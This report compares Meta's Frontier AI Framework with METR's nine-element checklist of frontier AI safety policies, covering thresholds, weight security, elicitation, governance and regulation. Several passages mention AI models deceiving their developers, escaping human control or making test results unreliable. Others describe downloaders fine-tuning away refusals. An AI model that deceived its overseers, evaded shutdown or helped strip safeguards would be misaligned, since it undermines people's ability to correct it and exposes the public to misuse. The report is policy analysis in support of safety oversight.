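# How Meta's framework fares in METR's comparisons of frontier AI safety policies

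## 2024: METR's comparison begins, without Meta

Meta, which develops the Llama family of AI models, published a policy in February 2025 on how it would handle catastrophic risks from its most capable systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has compared that policy twice with those of eleven other developers, looking for the same nine elements in each. METR credited Meta with eight of the nine in the March version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and with all nine in the December version.

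Meta received full marks because METR records whether a policy contains an element, but under several headings Meta promised less than its peers, or promised it more vaguely. In 2026 Meta replaced its first framework, the Frontier AI Framework, with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The 2025 versions of METR's comparison cover only the first framework.

### Frontier AI safety policies and METR

A frontier AI safety policy is a published document in which a company says how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The usual worries are that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack. Under most of these policies, the company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which it will require new safeguards, and tests whether any of its models is close to one. If a model is close, the company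 tightens security around it, limits what users can get out of it, or stops work until it has adequate protections.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first pilot followed that September, so METR is comparing documents built on an approach it prototyped. It has also worked with Meta on a pilot risk assessment. It takes no money from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. These ties give little reason to suspect bias for or against Meta in particular, since METR has run the same kind of pilot with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon.

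### The Seoul commitments

The AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted in May 2024, turned a practice of a few companies into something closer to an industry norm. On its opening day, sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release announcing the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Meta among the signatories.

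The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI governance documents. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it the company was to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. They also promised to assign internal responsibility for meeting these commitments and to be open about them in public, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

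The security clause asks for robust controls on "unreleased model weights", and that wording matters a good deal for Meta. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run and alter it. At the time, Meta's practice was to publish the weights of its best models for anyone to download, after which it could not recall them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used his statement in the UK government press release to promote Llama 3, "our latest state-of-the-art open source model". The Seoul text did not rule out such releases. A signatory could protect its weights until release and then publish them, provided it judged that the remaining risk stayed below its own thresholds.

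The text also allowed companies to define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. Meta later used this flexibility to tie its thresholds to how far a model would help bring about specified catastrophes.

The commitments had no enforcement mechanism. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, welcomed them in the same press release but added that regulation would have to accompany them. METR's index of published company policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without a framework, including the French developer Mistral AI. Meta published its framework in the month of the French summit.

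### Three companies, eight headings

METR published the first version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in August 2024, before most signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a policy. It counted three developers with detailed public commitments of the kind agreed in Seoul: Anthropic with its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. METR sorted what the three had in common under eight headings and quoted the relevant passages from each company. It mentioned Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, in a footnote. Meta had no entry because it had published nothing comparable and its deadline was still months away.

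METR did cite Meta in the 2024 versions as a source of test results. It cited the technical paper on Llama 3 in its discussion of biological weapons, and CyberSecEval, Meta's set of cybersecurity tests, in its discussion of cyberattacks. So Meta was already testing its models for two of the dangers that worried the other three companies, and publishing what it found. But it had not said publicly which results would make it hold a model back.

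In November 2024 METR issued an update covering the same three companies under the same eight headings. It included new text from Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic had revised in October. In August METR had written that language models offered no substantial improvement over a search engine to someone trying to make a biological weapon. In November METR removed that statement and reported instead that two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, had reached the company's "medium" risk threshold because they could help experts plan the use of known biological threats.

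By March 2025 nine more companies, including Meta, had published policies, and METR asked instead whether these newcomers had the components it had found in the original three. It renamed the heading on threat models "Capability Thresholds" and split the heading on halting development and deployment in two, which brought the number of headings to nine. The split matters because a company can promise not to release a model without promising to stop building it. Of the two commitments, the December 2025 table marks Amazon only for halting deployment and Magic only for halting development.

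The table below lists each element as METR describes it, next to the closest passage in the Seoul commitments. The pairings are this report's interpretation, not METR's.

| Element | What METR looks for | Nearest Seoul commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of specific AI abilities that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards | II: thresholds of intolerable risk |
| Model weight security | Measures to keep unauthorised people from getting hold of the weights | III: security for unreleased weights |
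| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access, or changes to the model, that prevent unauthorised use of its dangerous abilities | III: modifying how the system behaves |
| Conditions for halting deployment | A commitment to stop deploying a model if dangerous abilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready | IV: no deployment above the thresholds |
| Conditions for halting development | A commitment to stop developing a model in the same circumstances | IV: no development above the thresholds |
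| Full capability elicitation | An intention to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, so that the results do not understate them | None |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | A concrete schedule for testing, for example during training and before and after deployment | I: assessment across the life of the model |
| Accountability | Plans for oversight, from inside and outside the company, of how well it carries out the policy | VI to VIII: governance, transparency, outside involvement |
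| Updating the policy | An intention to revise the policy periodically, with a procedure for doing so | Preamble and VI: public updates, continuous review |

### A yardstick from closed-weight developers

In 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the weights of their strongest models private and offered access through their own products and APIs, while Meta released its strongest models' weights publicly. Because METR drew its checklist from those three companies' policies, it may have been measuring an open-weight developer against the practices of closed ones.

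Under METR's definition, a company can publish its model weights and still meet the checklist's item on model weight security, where a bias against Meta would be most likely. The definition concerns access by unauthorised people, and METR describes the aim as preventing theft and "unintentional release", neither of which covers deliberate publication. The closed companies' own policies also allow for publishing weights. In a passage that METR quoted in December 2025, Google DeepMind allows itself to accept a model's level of security if "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". In its passage on testing, OpenAI gives the release of weights as a reason to include further training of the model in the tests.

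Most of the checklist also matches the Seoul commitments, which Meta had already agreed to. METR presented its headings in 2024 as an elaboration of those commitments, and only capability elicitation has no clear counterpart in them. Meta eventually received every mark, which would be unlikely if the checklist were biased against open release.

A bias in the other direction is easier to see. Deployment mitigations include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring what it produces. METR notes that such measures work only while the developer has secure possession of the weights. Someone who has downloaded a model can train it to stop refusing and does not have to run the monitoring. A company that publishes its weights can therefore get the same mark for deployment mitigations in the table as a company whose safeguards stay in force, even though its own measures stop protecting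 anyone once the model is released.

The checklist also has no separate row for how a developer decides that a model is safe to release with open weights, although this is the most important decision with such models and can never be reversed. A company's count would be the same whether it had a careful answer or none. This omission is unsurprising in a list drawn from three developers who seldom faced the question with their best models. It probably didn't lower Meta's count, but it makes the count little help in assessing Meta's open-weight releases, which are what most set it apart.

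### What a mark means

METR lists a company under an element when it finds relevant text in the company's policy, and reprints that text below the heading so that readers can judge it for themselves. It gives no scores or partial credit.

A mark can therefore stand for very different promises. In the December 2025 version, both OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA get the mark for halting development. METR quotes OpenAI's rule that, for models that reach its "Critical" threshold, it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. For NVIDIA, METR quotes a sentence about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", with no indication of what would make a pause necessary.

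METR also reads its own definitions generously. It defines the last element as an intention to update the policy, "with protocols detailing how this will be done". Microsoft meets that definition, with a discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve and a named officer who reviews changes. METR also gives the mark to the South Korean company Naver for a sentence saying that its framework "will be continuously updated to keep up with changing environments", though that sentence includes no protocol. METR is similarly lenient on accountability. Its definition calls for internal and external oversight, but the passage it quotes from Naver describes only bodies inside the company. Anthropic, by contrast, commits to commissioning an outside review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures roughly once a year.

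METR compared documents, so a mark also doesn't show that a company keeps its word. An outsider would need evidence from inside the company to find out whether Meta or anyone else ran the promised tests, or would stop a project that crossed a threshold.

In a footnote to the December 2025 version, METR calls the report "descriptive, not prescriptive" and says that it does not represent METR's recommendations. That version also compares the policies with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53. METR warns that a gap between a policy and these rules need not mean that a company is breaking them, partly because "we may have overlooked a relevant element". The same warning applies equally to the table of nine elements. Where a mark is missing, as one was for Meta in March 2025, the company may have written nothing on the subject, or METR may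 have missed what it wrote.

Grading the policies would have been difficult in any case. METR points out that there is no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk, so there is no agreed place to set a threshold. A company that would act at the first sign of danger and one that would wait until catastrophe was close both have capability thresholds.

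## March 2025: the risks, thresholds and stopping rules in Meta's first framework

In March 2025, a month after Meta published its first framework, METR listed which of the twelve companies had each element but gave no totals. The totals below come from counting the companies in its table.

| Company | Elements | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42, Microsoft | 9 | None |
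| Meta | 8 | Timing of evaluations |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment, elicitation |
| Naver | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, elicitation |
| xAI | 5 | Halting deployment, halting development, elicitation, accountability |
| Cohere | 3 | Thresholds, deployment mitigations, halting deployment, halting development, elicitation, timing |
| Nvidia | 3 | Thresholds, halting deployment, halting development, elicitation, timing, accountability |

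Five companies did better than Meta on METR's checklist, but METR had based the checklist on the policies of three of them. Of the other companies, only Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, met every item.

### From outcomes to risk levels

Many companies set their thresholds by asking what a model can do. In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) starts from what it wants to prevent, and calls this an "outcomes-led approach". It has four steps:

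1. Meta names a catastrophic outcome. One example is the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill.
2. It works out how a model could help someone bring the outcome about, and describes an essential part of that path as a threat scenario. In this example, a small group gains enough scientific and practical ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work.
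3. It lists the enabling capabilities, which are the abilities a model would need for the scenario to succeed. Here they include PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and the ability to explain technical material to non-experts.
4. It tests the model and assigns a risk level according to how far the model would help someone carry out the scenario.

Meta first tests whether the model has all the enabling capabilities to a sufficient degree. If it doesn't, Meta continues training and monitoring it. If it does, Meta runs further tests to see whether the model would make the scenario possible.

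Meta gives two reasons for basing its thresholds on outcomes rather than on ability alone. First, the same ability can serve good and bad ends, so a threshold based on ability alone would restrict models that pose no catastrophic risk. Second, abilities change quickly, while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on Meta having thought of the right outcomes and scenarios.

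*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest for risk modelling, with 41%, largely because it publishes concrete threat scenarios, and highest for describing the outcomes it would not tolerate, with 75%.

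Overall, Meta came fourth with 21%, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and G42 (24%). The scorers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework. These scores cover only what companies commit to in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI Lab Watch, which rates companies' safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

### Which catastrophes count

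Meta lists six outcomes. Three concern cyberattacks:

- a fully automated break-in at a large company that follows the best security practices
- automated discovery and exploitation of serious unknown flaws in popular, well-protected software before defenders can fix them
- widespread economic damage from scams run at scale

The other three concern weapons:

- the spread of known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill
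- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known ones, to highly skilled people
- the development of high-impact biological weapons with new properties by highly skilled people

Meta set a high bar for the first two cyber outcomes. The break-in scenario assumes a victim with fully updated software and state-of-the-art defences. Google DeepMind also has a threshold, which METR quoted in March, for models that drastically cut the cost of attacking organisations with "a limited security posture". A model that made it much cheaper to attack poorly defended hospitals or town councils might cross that threshold without meeting Meta's description. But none of the cyber thresholds that METR quotes from other companies mentions scams.

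METR names biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the most common threats in the twelve policies. The concern about automated research is that it could speed up AI development so much that safeguards and oversight fall behind. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon all cover it. Meta treats it only as something that might enhance a model's other abilities, and promises to consider it when testing for cyber and weapons risks. Amazon similarly worries that automated research could speed up the development of models that pose those risks, but it gave automated research its own threshold.

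Meta's list also leaves out loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Naver and xAI list it by name, and Google DeepMind covers models that deceive their developers in pursuit of their own aims. Meta mentions deception only as something that could make test results unreliable.

Meta's framework also omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which seven of the other policies cover. The omission became less unusual after OpenAI rewrote its policy. In December 2025, METR listed only biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement for OpenAI.

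G42's list of risks was no longer than Meta's, with only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, yet G42 had all nine marks. METR gives the mark for capability thresholds whether a policy covers two kinds of risk or five, so Meta's narrow coverage did not lower its count.

### Critical, high and moderate

Meta sorts its models into three levels:

| Level | What Meta finds | What Meta does |
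|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stops development |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable one | Does not release the model, and works to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Releases the model, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the kind of release |

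Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone beyond what other available tools provide. Researchers can measure it by comparing the performance of a group that has access to the model with that of a control group. Meta sets no figure for "significant" uplift because, it says, the science of testing cannot yet support one. Senior decision-makers approve the final judgement. Most of Meta's peers are no more exact. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies at 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds.

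Meta also says it will weigh both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release any model below the critical level. That includes models at the high level, which its table says it will not release. The table is the firmer statement, but "significant" has no fixed meaning, so a model's expected benefits could influence which level Meta assigns it.

The stopping rule also depends on the words "in the planned deployment". If a model would be critical if anyone could download it, but Meta could make it safe enough behind filters in its own products, Meta could drop the plan to publish the weights and continue developing the model. That is reasonable if the filters work, and it means the stopping rule applies only when Meta has no deployment plan that it judges safe enough.

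### What "uniquely enable" requires

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published the most direct criticism of Meta's wording within days of the framework's release. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), it asked whether a model would still "uniquely" enable an attack if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same. Meta's glossary partly answers this by defining a model as critical if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this definition means a model is not critical if an attacker has a substitute.

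Suppose a model helps a novice get most of the way to making a known biological weapon, much further than the novice could get with search engines or other AI models. But the novice still needs a trained collaborator for one stage that the model handles badly.

Under Meta's rules this model would probably not be critical, because the first round of tests looks for all the enabling capabilities and the model lacks one. But the glossary could support the opposite answer, because the novice and the collaborator might well fail without the model. Meta doesn't say which test takes priority.

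Amazon's threshold, as METR quotes it, is "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. OpenAI's, in the rewritten policy that METR compared in December 2025, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. The version METR compared in March used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" instead. Neither company requires that the attack be impossible without its particular model. On the more natural reading, a very large contribution is enough, and the model crosses both thresholds. A strict reader could object that both companies use the word "enable", and the novice in this case still cannot manage alone.

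Crossing these thresholds has different consequences, so the comparison is less damaging to Meta than it looks. Amazon, and OpenAI at its "High" level, must put safeguards in place before deploying the model. Neither has to stop developing it, because OpenAI's rule on halting development applies only at its "Critical" level and METR found no such rule in Amazon's policy.

The right comparison is therefore with Meta's high level, which the model in this case would clearly reach. Meta defines significant uplift as help that "significantly enhances performance on key capabilities or tasks" needed for a catastrophe. Meta would not release the model until it had reduced the risk to moderate. All three companies would hold the model back until they had adequate safeguards. The phrase "uniquely enable" affects only whether Meta must also stop developing the model.

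The Center for AI Policy argued that a model that helps with only one important step would escape some safeguards, and that Meta had given itself grounds to apply safeguards to fewer models. This is true of the critical level, but the high level addresses much of the objection. Some doubt remains about testing, because Meta separates high from moderate models through closer evaluation, which it says "may include" uplift studies. If Meta skips those studies, it could miss a large uplift in a model that lacks one enabling capability.

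### The moving baseline

If another company in the worked case already offered a model that gave the novice the same help, OpenAI's answer would stay the same, because it measures assistance against the tools available in 2021. Meta lets the control group in an uplift study use existing AI models, so the measured uplift would shrink, perhaps enough to put the model at the moderate level, where Meta would release it.

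Meta's list includes only outcomes that are "net new", meaning that nobody can currently use existing tools to bring them about at the same scale or cost, or with the same level of skill. Meta also says it may remove outcomes that stop meeting this condition.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Meta, describes the danger of "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Several companies each release a model that adds only a little to what others already offer. No single release crosses a threshold, but the total risk still grows a great deal. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead. It could also lead a company to withhold a model when equally dangerous tools are already freely available.

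Other developers also use a moving baseline. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools, and Microsoft does the same, explicitly including open-weight models. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable system without comparable protections. The Frontier Model Forum notes that OpenAI must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

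The issue is more serious for Meta because it intended to keep publishing weights. If a competitor kept its model behind safeguards and Meta published the weights of an equally capable one, attackers would gain a model they could use without safeguards. A well-designed uplift study would detect the difference if the control group used the competitor's model with its safeguards on and the other group used Meta's with its safeguards removed. Meta's definition of an uplift study mentions only "existing AI models" and doesn't specify whether either group's model should have safeguards.

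### After a critical finding

If a model appears to uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta pauses development and begins a review. It first reduces the risk towards moderate as far as it can, then looks for other barriers between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds threat scenarios to the framework to cover them and reassesses the model, which can then move down to high risk. If it finds none, it keeps looking for mitigations and does not develop the model further until it has adequate ones.

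The argument for this is sound. Each threat scenario describes one essential part of a longer path to catastrophe. If a model gets an attacker past that part but another part remains as hard as before, the attacker still can't cause the catastrophe. A company that stopped at the first critical result would therefore sometimes stop unnecessarily.

But the review also lets Meta rewrite its criteria after a model has met them, when it has most to lose by stopping. None of the steps requires approval from anyone outside the company. A barrier that exists today may also disappear as other tools improve. A mistake would do limited damage at first, because Meta still could not release a model at the high level, but Meta would have resumed work on a model that its original rules required it to stop building.

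Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 50% for its commitment to stop, the same as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and higher than the other eight companies. They judged the promise to stop development clear, but were concerned that "uniquely enable" measures risk relative to what already exists and ignores how much harm a model could do in absolute terms.

### Urgent risks and "theoretical" ones

The Center for AI Policy also objected that Meta had considered only misuse, in which people do harm with a model's help. The group found it strange that Meta had not asked how AI agents could lead to catastrophe, since experts expected agents to be a major trend of 2025. Meta had defended its focus in the framework, saying it wanted to concentrate on "the most urgent catastrophic outcomes" and avoid spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks" that its technology might never plausibly pose.

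Meta turns this preference into four conditions that an outcome must meet. There must be a plausible path to it, with at least one scenario that Meta can simulate, because Meta could not otherwise set a testable threshold. The outcome must also be catastrophic, net new, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy once it happens.

These conditions do not justify leaving out loss of control, though. The Frontier Model Forum lists four very similar features of the risks that belong in such frameworks: added risk beyond existing tools, severity, a credible path to harm, and speed or irreversibility. It still counts advanced autonomous behaviour, including AI systems that act against human intentions, among three areas where a consensus is emerging. Meta must have judged that such behaviour was not yet plausible enough in its own models, but it gave no argument for this. Stelling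 and colleagues likewise credit Meta for publishing its conditions but fault it for not explaining why the excluded risks do not meet them.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that Meta and its peers cannot tell how large the total risk is from a list of identified risks, because the worst danger may not be on the list. They want companies to estimate the chance that they have missed something, and found that none of the five had a process for doing so.

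Meta partly addresses the risks missing from its list by promising periodic workshops, with outside experts "where relevant", to look for new catastrophic outcomes. Stelling and colleagues gave every company 10% or less for identifying unknown kinds of risk, which seems harsh on Meta given that promise. However, the workshops would lengthen the list without providing an estimate of what was still missing. Meta did add loss of control to the list in its second framework.

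## 2025: safeguards, testing and oversight, and the mark that changed

In March 2025 Meta lacked only the mark for the timing and frequency of evaluations, which calls for a concrete schedule. METR quoted nothing from Meta under that heading. In December METR gave Meta the mark and quoted two sentences from Meta's first framework. In them, Meta says it runs initial evaluations on "a first checkpoint", a copy of the model saved at some point during training, and will test further if the model does well enough on the enabling capabilities.

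METR did not explain the change, but it almost certainly came from METR interpreting the same text differently. Both sentences were already in version 1.1 of the framework, which Meta published a month before METR's March comparison. Under the other headings, METR's March and December comparisons quote the same passages from Meta, with the same page numbers. The December comparison also still includes Meta's description of the document as "the first iteration".

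Cohere, which builds AI for businesses, seems to have gained a mark in the same way. In December, METR credited it with deployment mitigations while still quoting Cohere's description of its policy as "the first published version".

### Two tests and no calendar

The new mark is generous. Meta's two sentences cover when testing starts but not how often it happens, and Meta does not say how far into training the first checkpoint comes. A sentence that METR does not quote supports Meta's case better: "We typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training." Together, these sentences describe an early test and a late one, although "typically" means that the repeat is Meta's usual practice rather than a commitment.

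Meta also monitors a model's performance throughout development, compares it with a group of similar models, and tests further as abilities grow. It doesn't say how much growth requires a test. For released models, it says only that it "may choose" to re-evaluate certain ones when it revises the framework.

Several other companies are more exact:

- Anthropic considers a comprehensive assessment necessary once a model has had four times the effective compute of the last one it fully assessed, or once six months of improvements have accumulated. Effective compute is a measure of training that counts gains in efficiency as well as computing power.
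- Microsoft runs a first round of tests during the main phase of training, after it and before deployment, and repeats them at least every six months.
- Naver aims to test its systems every quarter for loss-of-control risks, and sooner if performance has grown sixfold. This is a goal and not a firm commitment.

In the passages METR quotes in December, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their assessments to events, such as the first external deployment of a new model or a material increase in its abilities, rather than to a fixed schedule. Meta also sets no fixed interval, but its triggers are less clearly defined than theirs.

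The six-month rules exist because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its developer has finished training it. This is especially true of open-weight models, which anyone can keep improving. Meta could not withdraw such a model after a bad result in a later test, but it could still use the result to warn defenders and inform its decision about the next release.

### The December count

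Counting the companies in METR's December table gives these totals:

| Company | March | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42, Microsoft | 9 | 9 | None |
| Meta | 8 | 9 | Gains timing |
| Amazon | 8 | 8 | None |
| Magic | 7 | 7 | None |
| xAI | 5 | 6 | Gains halting deployment and accountability, loses timing |
| Naver | 5 | 5 | None |
| Nvidia | 3 | 5 | Gains halting development and accountability |
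| Cohere | 3 | 4 | Gains deployment mitigations |

Six companies now had every mark. xAI lost the mark that Meta gained, but for a different reason. In March, METR had credited xAI for a line in its draft policy about testing future models before public deployment. By December, xAI had replaced the draft, and METR quoted nothing from the new policy under that heading.

### Who the locks must keep out

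Meta sets its security for model weights by risk level. At the critical level it limits access to "a small number of experts" and protects the weights against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". At the high level it limits access to a core research team and promises protection without that qualifier. At the moderate level its measures "depend on the release strategy".

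The qualifier therefore applies only to the most dangerous models. "Technically feasible" is a fair concession, since no company can be sure of keeping out a determined government. "Commercially practicable" is harder to justify, because it lets Meta weigh the cost of protecting a model it considers too dangerous to develop further. Anthropic commits to deleting a model's weights if it can't meet its required security standard or adequately reduce the risk by other means.

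Meta also doesn't say which attackers its protections should stop, whereas Anthropic's standard for more dangerous models covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic also plans audits and tests by outside experts who try to break in.

Google DeepMind uses a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks. DeepMind recommends level 2 for models that cross its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that can fully automate it. DeepMind may accept a lower level than it recommends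 if that level matches the security that others apply to similar models.

An auditor could still test a company against either standard, for example by hiring a team to attack it as a criminal group would, but Meta's text contains no comparable standard. Nvidia is about as vague, promising "rigorous security protocols" and access for essential staff. METR gives all four companies the same mark.

### Safeguards that a download removes

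METR's deployment heading fits Meta's closed products better than its open models. Meta distinguishes three kinds of release: closed deployment inside the company or its products, limited release to trusted partners, and full release for open research and development. It gives four examples of safeguards, and publishing the weights affects each of them differently:

| Safeguard | After a full release |
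|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or further training, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests | A downloader can train the model again to undo it |
| Filtering for misuse, with procedures for responding to it | A downloader can run the model without the filter |
| Screening users against sanctions lists and blocking some locations | It can limit who downloads from Meta, but not who receives a copy |
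| Staged release, to let others prepare | The preparation lasts, but Meta cannot reverse the final stage |

A model is therefore ready for full release only if it is safe enough in the hands of someone who has removed its safeguards.

Suppose Meta rates a model high risk because tests show that it gives significant help with a biological weapon. Meta trains it to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens and tests it again with ordinary prompts. The model no longer gives significant help, so Meta lowers its rating to moderate and publishes the weights. Someone then downloads the model and trains away the refusals, which makes it high risk again.

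Meta's framework offers some protection against this mistake. Meta promises to assess whether risks will stay within its thresholds under the kind of release it plans. A good assessment for a full release would include an attempt to undo the refusals, but Meta doesn't commit to making that attempt. It explicitly promises to test how robust its safeguards are only for models it isn't considering for external release, and outsiders have the least chance to remove the safeguards from those models.

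The closed developers' policies are not much better models for this decision. Google DeepMind's policy allows the open release of models that have crossed a dangerous-capability threshold if the benefits outweigh the risks. Meta's wording is stricter on this point, because its table forbids the release of any model at the high level. DeepMind lists a separate condition that safeguards have brought the risk of severe harm to an appropriate level, but it doesn't explain how it would judge this once anyone could remove the safeguards.

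### Testing what an attacker could draw out

On capability elicitation, Meta says it prepares the test version of a model to account for "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that a particular attacker might use. Scaffolding is software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks.

OpenAI goes further in three ways. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It adjusts the tests to the access attackers would have, giving "finetuning if the weights will be released" as an example. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because elicitation techniques keep improving.

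Anthropic tests models without their safety training, on the assumption that someone might steal the weights, and does at least basic fine-tuning. Microsoft and G42 also include fine-tuning.

Meta's full text mentions fine-tuning as a safeguard and as part of normal development, but never as a way to draw out dangerous abilities. Its reference to tools could include fine-tuning software, and Meta says in general terms that it assesses how a model's capabilities might be enhanced. Still, fine-tuning is among the first things an attacker would try with downloaded weights, so Meta had more reason than any closed developer to name it.

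The phrase "current ecosystem" raises a further problem for open models, because someone can keep downloaded weights for years and combine them with tools that did not exist when Meta ran its tests.

Some of the other passages that earned the mark are no stronger than Meta's. Google DeepMind mentions scaffolding and "other augmentations" without naming fine-tuning. Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" but names no techniques in the passage METR quotes.

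### "A leadership team"

Meta's process for approving a release has three steps. Staff from several disciplines assess the risks, with outside experts "where appropriate". The research or product teams then review whatever risk remains after safeguards, with a wider group of reviewers "as needed". Finally, "a leadership team" asks for more information, requires more safeguards or approves the release.

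Meta does not say who is on that team or whom it reports to. The only reviewers always included come from the research or product teams, which may want the model released. Outside experts can advise on the assessment, but nobody outside Meta checks whether the company followed its rules.

When METR made its comparison, Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for its policy, let staff report breaches anonymously and was committed to the outside review of compliance described earlier. METR's *Published company policies* lists five newer versions of Anthropic's policy from 2026.

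G42 names the four posts on its governance board: its top lawyer, its head of technology risk and two officials in charge of responsible AI. The board reviews the company's most capable models for compliance and investigates reports of breaches. Even Cohere, which has only four marks, says its chief scientist makes the final decision on whether a product is ready.

METR notes that some companies may cover internal governance or breach prevention in other documents, and Meta may be one of them. Meta also argues that openness is a form of accountability, because outside researchers can examine a published model and check the company's claims about it. This is an advantage over closed developers, who choose which outsiders get close access. But with a full release, the researchers' findings come too late to inform the decision to publish, and if they find a dangerous ability that Meta missed,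 attackers will already have the weights.

Meta's commitment to update its framework is similarly loose. The company "expects" to revise the framework as technology and understanding develop, drawing on what it learns from deployed models, but it sets no date and names nobody who must approve changes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon promise a review at least once a year, and G42 promises an annual external review.

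### Two legal reference points

METR's December version includes two regulatory texts, California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code, and only the Senate bill is a law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

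Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

The table compares Meta's first framework with some of the provisions that METR quotes.

| Subject | Meta's first framework | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyberattacks and scams; chemical and biological weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Includes help with any of those weapons, and cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight |
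| Timing | First checkpoint, then "typically" near the end of training | Full assessment before release; new report on the most capable models at least every six months | Summary of assessments with each new model; regular summaries on risks from internal use |
| Elicitation | Tools and scaffolding | State-of-the-art methods, including fine-tuning | None quoted |
| Accountability | An unnamed leadership team | Defined responsibilities at each level of the company | Internal governance, and an anonymous channel for staff concerns |
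| Updates | Expected, with no schedule | Review at least every 12 months; a log of changes | Review at least once a year; publication of major changes within 30 days, with reasons |

The EU Code also requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model. This requirement addresses the mistake in the worked case above more directly than anything in Meta's framework. Neither the Code nor SB 53 rules out open release in the passages METR quotes. The Code requires protection against theft and "unauthorised releases", and SB 53, like the Seoul commitments, refers to "unreleased model weights".

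These differences do not show that Meta broke any rule. As METR notes, a company may fall outside a regulation's scope, the requirements may not yet apply, or the company may keep separate documents to show compliance.

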